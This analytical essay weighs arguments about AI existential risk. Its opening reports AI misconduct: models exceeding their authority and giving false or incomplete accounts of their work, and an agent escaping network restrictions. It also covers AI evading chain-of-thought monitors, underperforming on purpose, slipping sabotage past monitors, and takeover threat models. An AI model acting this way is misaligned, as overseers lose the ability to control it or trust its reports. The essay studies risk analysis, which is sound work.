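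The new precautions didn't prevent another escape. On September 20, an agent in training that should have been offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming training on October 1 without internet access, it had AI agents try to break out of its test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it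 had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of the optimistic version, because it covers detection, restraint and repair. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it exceeded its authority more often and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, so fixing one fault may have worsened another.

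Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI kept the same base model, said it would look for the cause, and planned further reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months after the cancellation. The passages of its system card that Mowshowitz quotes rate it about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. That is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The repair was good enough for OpenAI to release the model, but it seems incomplete.

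Optimists would have predicted visible failures and a response to them. Pessimists might also have predicted visible failures, but many expected companies to continue anyway. Even Christiano doubted that institutions would respond well, so the pauses are somewhat better than he feared. But the pauses were short, and at least one early sign went unheeded. OpenAI's agents developed their message board during training runs that began in May and June, and according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, someone decided not to halt work or tell more senior staff.

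These events favour the optimistic version by a ratio of perhaps 1.5. They come mostly from one company, and several followed from the same July attack, so they should count as one piece of evidence rather than one per pause.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 struggled to control what it wrote in its reasoning, which the company considered good news, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI's New Safety Metric* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a press report.

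That reassurance lasted about six months. According to Forkast's account of the Astra system card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1 per cent on this kind of control and GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was also less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and stressed that most of the findings came from tests in which it had told the model to hide.

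The same overview reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often for serious misbehaviour. But flags can drop either because a model misbehaves less or because monitors catch less of its misbehaviour. For example, if a model misbehaves in 10 tasks out of 1,000 and monitors catch 80 per cent of these, they raise 8 flags. If its successor misbehaves just as often but monitors catch only 40 per cent, they raise 4. Nothing shows that this happened with Astra, and monitors also look at a model's actions. But once a model hides more, a good score is weaker evidence of good behaviour, and the UK institute's results also point to more misbehaviour in at least one kind of test.

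The loss of visibility also has causes besides the model's own skill. Astra uses looped transformers, which repeat some of their computation internally before writing anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all. Developers can also damage the chain of thought by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had graded some models' written reasoning during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

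The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card reports that it evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested. Mowshowitz thinks this monitoring will soon be of little use where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors reading both reasoning and actions can still catch individual attempts at sabotage.

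Yudkowsky's items 27 and 31, on thoughts that become harder to detect and on AIs that behave well to deceive, would lead us to expect a finding like this. Optimists had called the method fragile, so they can't have been very surprised, but the optimistic version needs developers to keep noticing problems as models improve. The finding favours the pessimistic version by about 2 to 1. It would be stronger evidence if Astra had evaded monitors on its own initiative, and weaker if another way to inspect models were ready to take over. OpenAI says only that such methods are important to develop.

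One of the DeepMind team's cruxes was whether AI would become useful for alignment before it became capable of advanced deception. In 2026 the two arrived within weeks of each other, with the automated repairs published in August and the evidence that Astra could evade monitors in September.

### What would move each side

Multiplying the four ratios gives 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5, or about 1.1, so a reader who started at even odds between the two versions would end at 53 per cent for the optimistic one. A reader who thought the monitoring result was four times as likely under the pessimistic version, rather than twice, would end at 36 per cent. The four ratios aren't fully independent, because a model that can hide its behaviour also makes the evidence about repair and warning less reliable.

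Chen and colleagues suggest a project that could give a cleaner test: training a program to predict a new model's rare or novel failures from the failures of earlier models. A simpler version needs no program. When a company finds a serious failure, it could record whether anyone had seen a milder form in a weaker model, and whether the earlier repair had held. If nearly every serious failure over several generations had been seen earlier in a milder form, and if repairs survived long further training, the pessimistic version would be much harder to defend. A pessimist could still say that the last step will be different, but should say in advance how many successful steps would count against that view.

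People who expect early failures to teach developers enough should become less confident if a serious failure appears without a milder one before it, or if a fix passes every test and then fails in a more capable model. The same applies if a company releases a model that the company's monitors can no longer reliably watch.

The next test may come soon. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), published on November 24, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that unreleased models outperform anything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research but have been harder to control in internal tests. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Neither company has committed to stopping, though Anthropic says it delayed one stage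 of pre-training to strengthen safety. If the companies hold these models back until repairs work, that would support the part of the optimistic version that the short pauses tested least. Keeping a model from the public while using it freely inside the company would not support it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

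## Finding the arguments that survive when a shared premise is removed

To run the removal test on the premise that capable AI will pursue goals coherently, suppose that no AI system ever pursues a coherent goal of its own and that the writer's other beliefs stay the same. An AI may still be very capable, work for months on an assigned task, make serious mistakes and obey terrible instructions. But it stops when its users tell it to, and it carries no aims from one task into the next. The coffee robot lets people switch it off, and every argument that ends with AI systems seizing power for their own purposes fails.

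### Power that people use

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people in most domains, is the power it confers, whether people or runaway machines wield it. This danger doesn't require a machine rebellion. He thinks that many people find a rebellion implausible and then dismiss existential risk altogether, which would make sense only if every argument for the risk required one.

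Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an ASI to help cause a pandemic. The AI does what its user wants. One reply is that developers will train AI to refuse. Nielsen answers that militaries and many open-source groups will want unrestricted versions, and that people can remove safeguards cheaply. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model so that it gave far more dangerous help.

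The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a counterexample to another reply, that nobody really wants to end the world. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse. According to one historian, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, and Nielsen worries that ASI would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

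By the negation test, his argument needs four other premises:

1. There is some cheap and easy technology, which he calls a "recipe for ruin", that could kill nearly everyone.
2. ASI will find it much sooner than people would have.
3. Somebody will use it.
4. Defences won't keep up.

The first is a version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen thinks it is probably true, but an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and Nielsen says neither of them can prove their view. For people who doubt that a tiny effort could do enormous damage, he gives the example of fire, which anyone can start for free. By one estimate, fire costs the United States about 1.9 per cent of its national income, mostly for protection. In a postscript, Nielsen also admits he assumes that ASI will become cheap after a very expensive start.

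### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that no AI has to plan. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose to those that don't, and most people lose the wages that gave them influence as customers.

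Governments would change in a similar way. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and the same might be true of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, which limits what a government can do to its people, but automated forces would remove that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues think that an obvious remedy, having the state share out the wealth that AI produces, would move the problem elsewhere, because citizens who live on state payments lose their economic influence over the state, and the state gains influence over them.

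This argument survives the first removal because the AI systems it describes only follow incentives that institutions already have. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the account on other grounds, objecting that its feedback runs only one way, with each loss of influence causing the next. He expects people to organise and thinks conflict could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop it, and they answer that companies will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. That explains why resistance would be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail, especially early on, when a strike could still stop the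 economy.

### Harmful users and concentrated power

The argument from deliberate misuse survives most clearly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system can cause harm by following its user's instructions correctly, so making AI more obedient gives no protection. To support this argument, they explain, researchers must compare people who use AI with similar people who use ordinary sources, because a model that answers questions well may still not help anyone succeed in a laboratory.

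In the argument from concentration of power, a small group uses AI for surveillance, persuasion and automated force until nobody can remove the group from power. The group's intentions needn't be bad. In its earlier list, AI Impacts imagines a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. If they had far more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with machines that feel pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each would see the other's future as a catastrophe.

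These two routes depend on opposite conditions, since misuse by small groups becomes more likely as more people get powerful AI and concentration of power becomes more likely as fewer do. If a government restricts the best systems to a few trusted organisations, it reduces the first danger and may increase the second. Sienicki and Sienicki add that concentration alone doesn't amount to catastrophe. Somebody still has to explain how the group's influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections or rivals can't correct it.

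### Removing a second premise

Now suppose that AI also fails to exceed people at most work, though it may still beat them at particular tasks, as it already does at chess. The table shows how each removal affects the two arguments above and the ten items in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a later version of the eleven-item list.

| Argument | No AI has goals of its own | AI also doesn't exceed people at most work |
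|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | falls | falls |
| Second species | falls | falls |
| Loss of control via inferiority | survives | falls |
| Loss of control via speed | survives | weaker |
| Human non-alignment | survives | weaker |
| Catastrophic tools | survives | survives |
| Powerful black boxes | survives | weaker |
| Multi-agent dynamics | survives | survives |
| Large impacts | survives | weaker |
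| Expert opinion | unclear | unclear |
| Nielsen: the power that ASI confers | survives | falls |
| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment | survives | falls |

The second species argument belongs in the first column because it assumes, without saying so, that AI has goals of its own. People came to dominate other animals while pursuing food, land and safety, and a more able "species" that wanted nothing would have no reason to do the same. Expert opinion is hard to classify because the experts may have had any of the other arguments in mind. AI Impacts reports that their median estimates of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment are often between 0.4 and 5 per cent. To find out how much these estimates depend on the premise, somebody would have to ask the experts for a second estimate that assumes AI has no goals of its own.

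Seven of the ten arguments survive removing the first premise, but they aren't seven distinct reasons. AI Impacts' earlier list had separate entries for a vulnerable world, lone attackers and catastrophic accidents, which the later list largely covers under "catastrophic tools". A footnote says that the arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* similarly advised against asking readers for a likelihood ratio for each argument, because the ratios aren't independent.

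Some items also survive because their claims are so modest. The "large impacts" argument is only that AI will change a lot and that large changes tend to bring large risks. AI Impacts notes that the world's electricity supply also has large impacts, yet nobody considers electricity companies an existential threat.

Three arguments hold without the first premise but fail without the second. Nielsen's argument assumes superintelligence, Kulveit and colleagues' requires machines that outcompete people in almost every role, and loss of control via inferiority requires AI to make better decisions than people do. A list of these three would look varied because they concern weapons, economics and delegation, but a single finding about the limits of AI could defeat them all. If AI takes fifty years to exceed people, the arguments would still apply, only later, as Nielsen says of his own.

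The catastrophic tools argument survives because one specialised ability might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that a system needn't outperform people at everything to be dangerous, but say this doesn't show that moderately capable AI could cause a permanent catastrophe. The philosophers Müller and Cannon reach a similar conclusion in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), though they reject the standard argument for a different reason. They think it is unsound because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the claim that superintelligence would escape our control assumes a mind like ours but better, which could presumably reconsider its goals, while orthogonality assumes only skill at reaching whatever goal the system has. They still grant that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage.

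Jedlička suggests a danger that may not depend on either premise. He thinks the expectation of superintelligence could itself cause serious social conflict, as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. But he presents this as a source of disruption and doesn't claim it would end in extinction.

The two removals can have very different effects on a probability. Suppose a reader gives a 70 per cent chance that AI will exceed people at most work and, independently, a 30 per cent chance that it will pursue goals of its own. The reader thinks a catastrophe is 40 per cent likely if both happen, 10 per cent likely if AI exceeds people but has no such goals, and 1 per cent likely if it doesn't exceed them. The total is

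0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 14 per cent.

Removing the premise about goals lowers the estimate to 7 per cent, and removing the premise about ability lowers it to 1 per cent. The inputs are invented, but someone with similar beliefs should care more about evidence on ability than on goals, even if most of the arguments they have read concern goals.

### What the surviving arguments share

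Sienicki and Sienicki don't rank the assumptions behind AI risk, because the ranking would depend on the pathway. How much a system can do unsupervised matters a great deal if the system itself is misaligned, and may matter little if a person is directing it. They advise comparing the pathways behind two estimates before comparing the estimates. They also write the total in a way that keeps slow routes separate from sudden ones:

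P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe).

Here, Q is the chance that people survive a catastrophe and keep or recover both a working civilisation and control over their future. If a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance, Q is 80 per cent and the slow routes have a 3 per cent chance, the total risk is 5 per cent. A reader who considers only disasters would get 2 per cent, in effect assuming that gradual disempowerment can't happen.

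Every pathway also needs an explanation of why the loss is permanent, and the surviving arguments tend to rely on the same one, that institutions won't adapt in time. Nielsen's argument requires defences to fall behind new weapons. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires governments and culture to fail to correct the economy, and the argument about concentration of power requires courts and voters to fail to restrain a small group. If institutions adapt in time, all three arguments fail. So a pessimist who gives up the premise about goals may end up with a new list of arguments that also share a premise.

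Optimists often rely on the opposite premise, as the earlier table shows. To test them, assume that institutions won't adapt in time. Several of the sceptical replies that Nielsen discusses then fail:

- People can turn the systems off. (Somebody has to be willing and able to do it against powerful interests.)
- Few people want to destroy the world, so it is enough to watch those who do. (Somebody has to watch them.)
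- Society will deal with problems as they arise, as it did with the hole in the ozone layer.

The reply that such weapons may be physically impossible survives, because it is a claim about nature. The main claim of *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher's answer to AI Impacts, also survives for now. The researcher accepts that the risk is real but thinks it is far enough away for work on both capabilities and safety to continue. But if institutions never adapt, extra time helps only if technical safety work succeeds without them.

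### Whether the conclusion is still the same

The arguments that survive when the premise about goals is removed may support a different conclusion from the original list, so adding them up may not show that the case for doom is still strong. Yudkowsky's list is about AI systems killing everyone. In gradual disempowerment, nobody has to die at first. Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly lead to extinction, but they also describe a milder version in which people stay rich while losing their say in how the economy develops. In the arguments about misuse and concentration, people rather than AI systems make the decisive choices.

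Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence. They say extinction needs its own argument, since people live in many places and some might adapt even to an extreme disaster. AI Impacts avoids this difficulty in its earlier list by choosing a conclusion that covers both extinction and a drastic, long-lasting limit on human influence. The surviving arguments belong on a list with that conclusion, but they would add little to one concluding that AI will kill everyone. Anyone using the removal test should therefore write down the conclusion first and keep its wording fixed.

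The wording also affects what people should do. If the danger is AI takeover, alignment work reduces it. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems isn't enough to solve the problem they describe, and Nielsen thinks much alignment work makes matters worse, because it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development. Someone who sees only a combined total can't tell that these dangers may call for opposite policies.

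A reader may also suspect that some pessimists settled on their conclusion first and replace the arguments as they fail. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, traced a change of this kind. Early arguments, above all Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, combined misaligned AI with a sudden jump in ability and concluded that catastrophe was likely. Christiano and Grace later dropped the assumption of a sudden jump. Other writers dropped misalignment too, and argued from misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. The later arguments were generally less detailed, and Adamczewski thought the risks that didn't depend on misalignment were rarely existential in scale.

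The mix of arguments may have changed without anybody changing their mind. A commenter on the summary pointed out that some people in 2010 surely already thought the main danger was bad people using AI. They may since have joined the community that worries about AI risk. An individual can also have a good reason to switch arguments. Nielsen says his point isn't new, and Bostrom published the vulnerable world hypothesis in 2019, so neither looks like a recent invention to rescue a failed argument.

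The best check on an individual writer is whether their probability moved when they gave up a premise. The reader in the example above started at 14 per cent and should drop to 7 on giving up the premise about goals. To stay at 14, they would have to raise the chance of catastrophe by other routes from 10 to about 19 per cent, and say what they had learned that justified the increase. The same check works on an optimist who first said that superintelligence was impossible, then that it was far away, and now that institutions will cope. The check requires knowing how much weight each argument had beforehand, which few writers record. According to the summary, it wasn't always clear in 2019 which arguments motivated the people working on AI risk.

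## A ten-item list worked through from start to finish

A list of ten reasons is short enough to take through the whole procedure. Rob Bensinger wrote *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* in April 2023 to explain the basics behind Yudkowsky's longer list. He also helped edit Soares's post on ways to fail. He describes the ten items as claims that raise his probability of an existential catastrophe, and says they don't all have to be true for that probability to be high.

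Most of the items are about AI killing everyone, so "ruin" below means that a misaligned AI kills everyone. Bensinger writes about STEM-level AI, meaning AI that can reason about science, technology, engineering and mathematics as well as people can.

### The items and what they leave out

The last column gives a premise that each item needs before it can support ruin.

| Item | Bensinger's claim | What it also needs |
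|---|---|---|
| 1 | STEM-level AI will vastly outperform people at once, or very soon | Better science quickly becomes enough power to defeat everyone |
| 2 | Most plans that achieve a very hard technological goal would kill everyone | AI picks plans roughly as a random draw would |
| 3 | Current methods lead to something more like a random plan than a plan by brilliant people | Nobody changes how AI picks plans first |
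| 4 | Complicated machinery in the human brain makes the difference, and AI won't have it by default | Learning from human writing doesn't reproduce that machinery |
| 5 | STEM-level AI is probably not 50 years away, and could be 5 or 15 | Alignment takes longer than that |
| 6 | Nobody knows how to align AI, or knows much more than ten years ago | The next few years will be like the last ten |
| 7 | Complex new software usually goes wrong in ways nobody expected | Developers can't repair the fault afterwards |
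| 8 | Neither AI researchers nor the wider world take the problem seriously | They won't start in time |
| 9 | AI is opaque, and developers can train it only on stand-ins for what they want | The stand-ins aren't good enough, and better tools won't arrive in time |
| 10 | Developers lack abilities that a safe civilisation would have, such as checking what an AI is thinking about | Safety requires those abilities, and they won't arrive in time |

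Item 2 is a thought experiment in which someone randomly picks a plan from all those that would accomplish a very hard task, such as inventing a way to run human brains as software. Shorter plans are more likely to be picked. Bensinger says that carrying out the plan would almost certainly kill everyone because of instrumental convergence, since people are both a resource and a threat.

Alexander Turner, who helped prove the best-known theorem on power-seeking, objects to item 2 in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). He imagines standing in a corridor between a room with apples and a room with bananas, whose doors close behind him. The building prevents him from eating both, but his tastes decide which room he enters. Similarly, the world may make safe plans rare or less likely to succeed, but whether an AI picks a dangerous plan also depends on how it chooses.

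Bensinger supplies the missing premise in item 3, so items 2 and 3 together form one argument. Item 4 gives a reason to believe item 3.

A commenter on Turner's post replied that a fact about most plans can still be a good first explanation. If somebody closes a door between two equal containers of gas, neither container will end up with more than 55 per cent of the particles, because so few arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked every particle could in principle produce a more uneven split, but the person closing the door has no such device. The commenter left open whether AI resembles the gas. Turner allows that training hard for success might produce AI that picks dangerous plans, largely because there are so many dangerous plans.

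Readers of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* raised other doubts about these items. One noted that a plan that includes taking over the world may be longer than one that doesn't, so the harmless plan would be more likely to be drawn. Another thought that language models learn much the same internal concepts as human brains, because they learn from human writing. That would count against items 3 and 4, but the commenter added that it wouldn't make AI safe, since people aren't aligned with one another by default either.

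For item 1, Bensinger cites Go, in which programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best within a year. One reader answered that most of his evidence shows only that intelligence has a high ceiling, just as physics allows buildings far taller than 500 metres but nobody expects a sudden jump to 50,000. A commenter on *The Problem* (2025), a later introduction from Yudkowsky's institute, disputed a similar claim about how soon AI outdoes people at a task. The commenter argued that even Go fits the claim only if time is counted from when a program can beat one of the top 1,000 professionals.

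Items 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 depend on the unstated premise that the situation of April 2023 will last until dangerous AI arrives. Item 5 is partly an argument for that premise, since less can change in five years than in fifty. Item 7 doesn't need the premise, because it relies on the long record of software proving less reliable than its makers hoped.

### Three roots

The ten items reduce to three root premises:

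- **Power:** within a few years of matching human scientists, AI can defeat humanity (item 1).
- **Plans:** unless somebody changes how it chooses, such an AI will pick plans that kill everyone (items 2 to 4).
- **No remedy:** nobody aligns AI or holds it back in time (items 5 to 10).

Ruin by this route requires all three premises, so the case is conjunctive. Bensinger, following Soares, calls disaster disjunctive. This is true within the power premise, because speed, mathematical ability or more hardware might each be enough to put AI far ahead. But even ten ways to get ahead lead to ruin only if the other two premises hold. Bensinger also concedes that the disjunctive framing doesn't prove a high risk by itself, since NASA usually launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right.

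The wording of the power premise can greatly change the total. One commenter on the list put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent but the chance of a sudden jump within about a month at only 5 per cent. If the premise required the sudden jump, this commenter's total could not exceed 5 per cent. Bensinger replied that he meant people won't have decades to work with STEM-level AI, not that they won't have twelve months. He said two and a half years would hardly change his estimate, while six would start to feel significantly more hopeful.

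### Bensinger's own version

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical statement of the argument, with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger responded in May 2023 with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. It has four substantive premises, the first three of which describe what happens unless there is a breakthrough:

1. A STEM-level AI that understands its situation and doesn't value human survival will want to kill everyone if it can.
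2. Such an AI won't value human survival.
3. Early STEM-level AI will become capable enough to understand its situation and to kill everyone.
4. There will very probably be no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination first.

He adds a linking premise that ruin is very likely if these four hold. He also warns that people's actual reasons for expecting ruin are many separate lines of evidence, not a neat deduction.

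His third premise is the power premise and his fourth is the premise that there will be no remedy. The first two divide the plans premise into what the AI values and what it would do as a result, which makes it easier to see what is missing. One commenter pointed out that an AI indifferent to people would want to kill them only if it was confident it could replace everything they do to keep it running. Another objected that the first premise assumes coherent goal pursuit, an assumption Bensinger had avoided in the ten items by writing about plans instead of goals.

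One reader complained that all the sources Bensinger linked for the third premise share a premise of their own, that thinking alone can give an AI a decisive lead in technology. The reader thinks extra intelligence brings diminishing returns because new technology also needs experiments. Someone made the same point about the ten items, saying that if a centrifuge needs an hour, no amount of intelligence will make it finish sooner.

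### The support, calculated three ways

Every probability from here on is illustrative. Suppose a reader initially gives each root an independent 50 per cent chance, so that ruin by this route has a 12.5 per cent chance. Suppose also that each item alone doubles the odds of the root it supports.

| How the reader counts | Power | Plans | No remedy | Ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent items | 2 to 1 (67%) | 8 to 1 (89%) | 64 to 1 (98%) | 58% |
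| Each shared argument once | 2 to 1 (67%) | 2 to 1 (67%) | 4 to 1 (80%) | 36% |
| The same, with two roots linked | 67% | 67% | 80% overall, 90% if power holds | 40% |

In the first row, all the items are independent and each one counts in full for its root. Further items about the lack of a remedy would add almost nothing. Even if they made the lack of a remedy certain, ruin would be only 59 per cent likely, because power and plans would still be uncertain. A reader who ignored the roots and let every item double the odds of ruin itself would get odds of 1,024 to 7, or a probability of 99 per cent.

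In the second row, items 2 to 4 count as one argument. Items 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 also count once, because they share the premise that the situation of 2023 will last. Item 7 counts separately. The chance of ruin is

2/3 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 36 per cent.

The third row allows for a link between power and remedy. If AI gains power quickly, people have less time to find a remedy. One commenter went further and said that all of Bensinger's other points depend on item 1, since slower progress would let people deal with problems as they appear. Suppose the chance that nobody finds a remedy is 90 per cent if the power premise is true and 60 per cent if it is false. That still averages 80 per cent, but the chance of ruin becomes

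2/3 × 2/3 × 0.9 = 40 per cent.

Stronger links between the roots could raise this further, though never above 67 per cent, the probability of the least likely root.

Because the other roots depend on it in this way, the power premise is the one to vary. If the 90 per cent figure and the plans premise stay fixed, the chance of ruin is 0.6 times the chance of the power premise:

| Chance of the power premise | Chance of ruin |
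|---|---|
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 54% |

Moving from one end of this range to the other triples the answer, even if the reader's views on the other nine items stay the same.

The items about 2023 also need checking against later evidence. OpenAI has since paused training over safety problems, which weakens item 8, and AI agents have repaired known faults in small models, which weakens item 6. But newer models are better at evading monitors, which strengthens item 9. These findings roughly cancel out, so the 80 per cent can stay.

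### Whether the whole model could be wrong

Bensinger considers the objection that an unnoticed reasoning error could make many of his arguments fail together. He answers that the core concern is simple enough to fit in a tweet, and that many more paths lead to disaster than to a good future. Neither answer removes the problem. A simple case rests on few premises, so an error in one of them does more damage, and the many paths to disaster may all depend on the same premises.

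He also quotes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Aryeh Englander, who couldn't see how anyone could be so confident of disaster. Yudkowsky said that people can't "milk" uncertainty for good outcomes. If you have a theory that your rocket will explode, being unsure how rockets work shouldn't make you more hopeful about the landing. Englander distinguished this from uncertainty about whether the theory is right. He argued that other informed people have theories that imply much less risk, and that giving those theories some weight should lower the estimate.

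For example, a reader might put 70 per cent on the three-root model, which gives 40 per cent, and 30 per cent on a rival model that gives 5 per cent:

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 30 per cent.

Yudkowsky replied that even a doomed world contains many people who say it isn't doomed, so their existence is no evidence of safety. That is a good argument against counting optimists but a weaker one against weighing their reasons, which may be better in a safe world than in a doomed one. But the adjustment is right only if the reader hasn't already lowered the probabilities of the roots because of the same rival model.

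### Four errors made on purpose

Each of these errors makes the list look weaker than it is. The starting point is the 40 per cent from the third row.

#### Treating an undisputed premise as a shared root

All ten items assume that computers will keep working. A reader who treats this as the common root might count the whole list as one argument and double the odds of ruin only once, from 1:7 to 2:7, which lowers the answer to 22 per cent. But nobody doubts this premise, so the reader should have left it out when mapping the list.

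#### Discounting twice for the same overlap

The reader has already counted items 2 to 4 as one argument. They then read Turner's objection, notice again that item 2 needs item 3, and halve the odds on the plans premise from 2 to 1 to even:

2/3 × 1/2 × 0.9 = 30 per cent.

The figure for the plans premise is now back where it started, as if the three items gave it no support. Turner's objection could justify a lower figure if it persuaded the reader that item 3 is probably false, but that would be a judgement about item 3, not about the overlap.

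#### Treating similar wording as dependence

In item 7 Bensinger compares AI to "undocumented spaghetti code", and in item 9 he calls it very opaque. These sound alike but rest on different evidence. A new tool for reading neural networks could refute item 9, but it wouldn't change the history of computer security that supports item 7. A reader who mistook them for the same point and dropped item 7 would halve the odds against a remedy, given fast-growing power, from 9:1 to 4.5:1, which is an 82 per cent chance of no remedy. The chance of ruin would fall to 36 per cent.

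#### Assuming that a shared premise is weak

The number of arguments that need a premise doesn't show whether the premise is true. Learning that everything depends on the power premise is therefore no reason to cut its probability from 67 to 40 per cent, which would lower the chance of ruin to 24 per cent.

The power premise may even be more than 67 per cent likely, because Bensinger gives several reasons for it within item 1. People have tiny working memories, evolution never selected them for science, and software gets better with more hardware. If these three reasons each doubled the odds independently, the probability of the power premise would rise to 89 per cent and the probability of ruin to 53 per cent. Those figures are probably too high, since all three reasons concern AI's ability to think, and the objection about experiments applies to all of them.

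### Reporting the result

A report on Bensinger's list could begin like this:

- **Conclusion:** a misaligned AI kills everyone, by a route that needs all three roots.
- **Estimate:** 40 per cent (illustrative), or from 18 to 54 per cent as the power premise goes from 30 to 90.
- **Not included:** deliberate misuse, gradual disempowerment and other routes that survive if a root is false.

The rest of the form shows how much each root matters.

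| Root | Probability | Chance of ruin if the root is true | What would change the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 67% | 60% | Six years of work with STEM-level AI that still couldn't defeat humanity would lower it |
| Plans | 67% | 60% | AI that keeps choosing safe plans under heavy pressure to succeed, as its abilities grow, would lower it |
| No remedy | 80% | 50% | A reliable way to check what a capable AI is planning would lower it, and a repair that failed in a stronger model would raise it |
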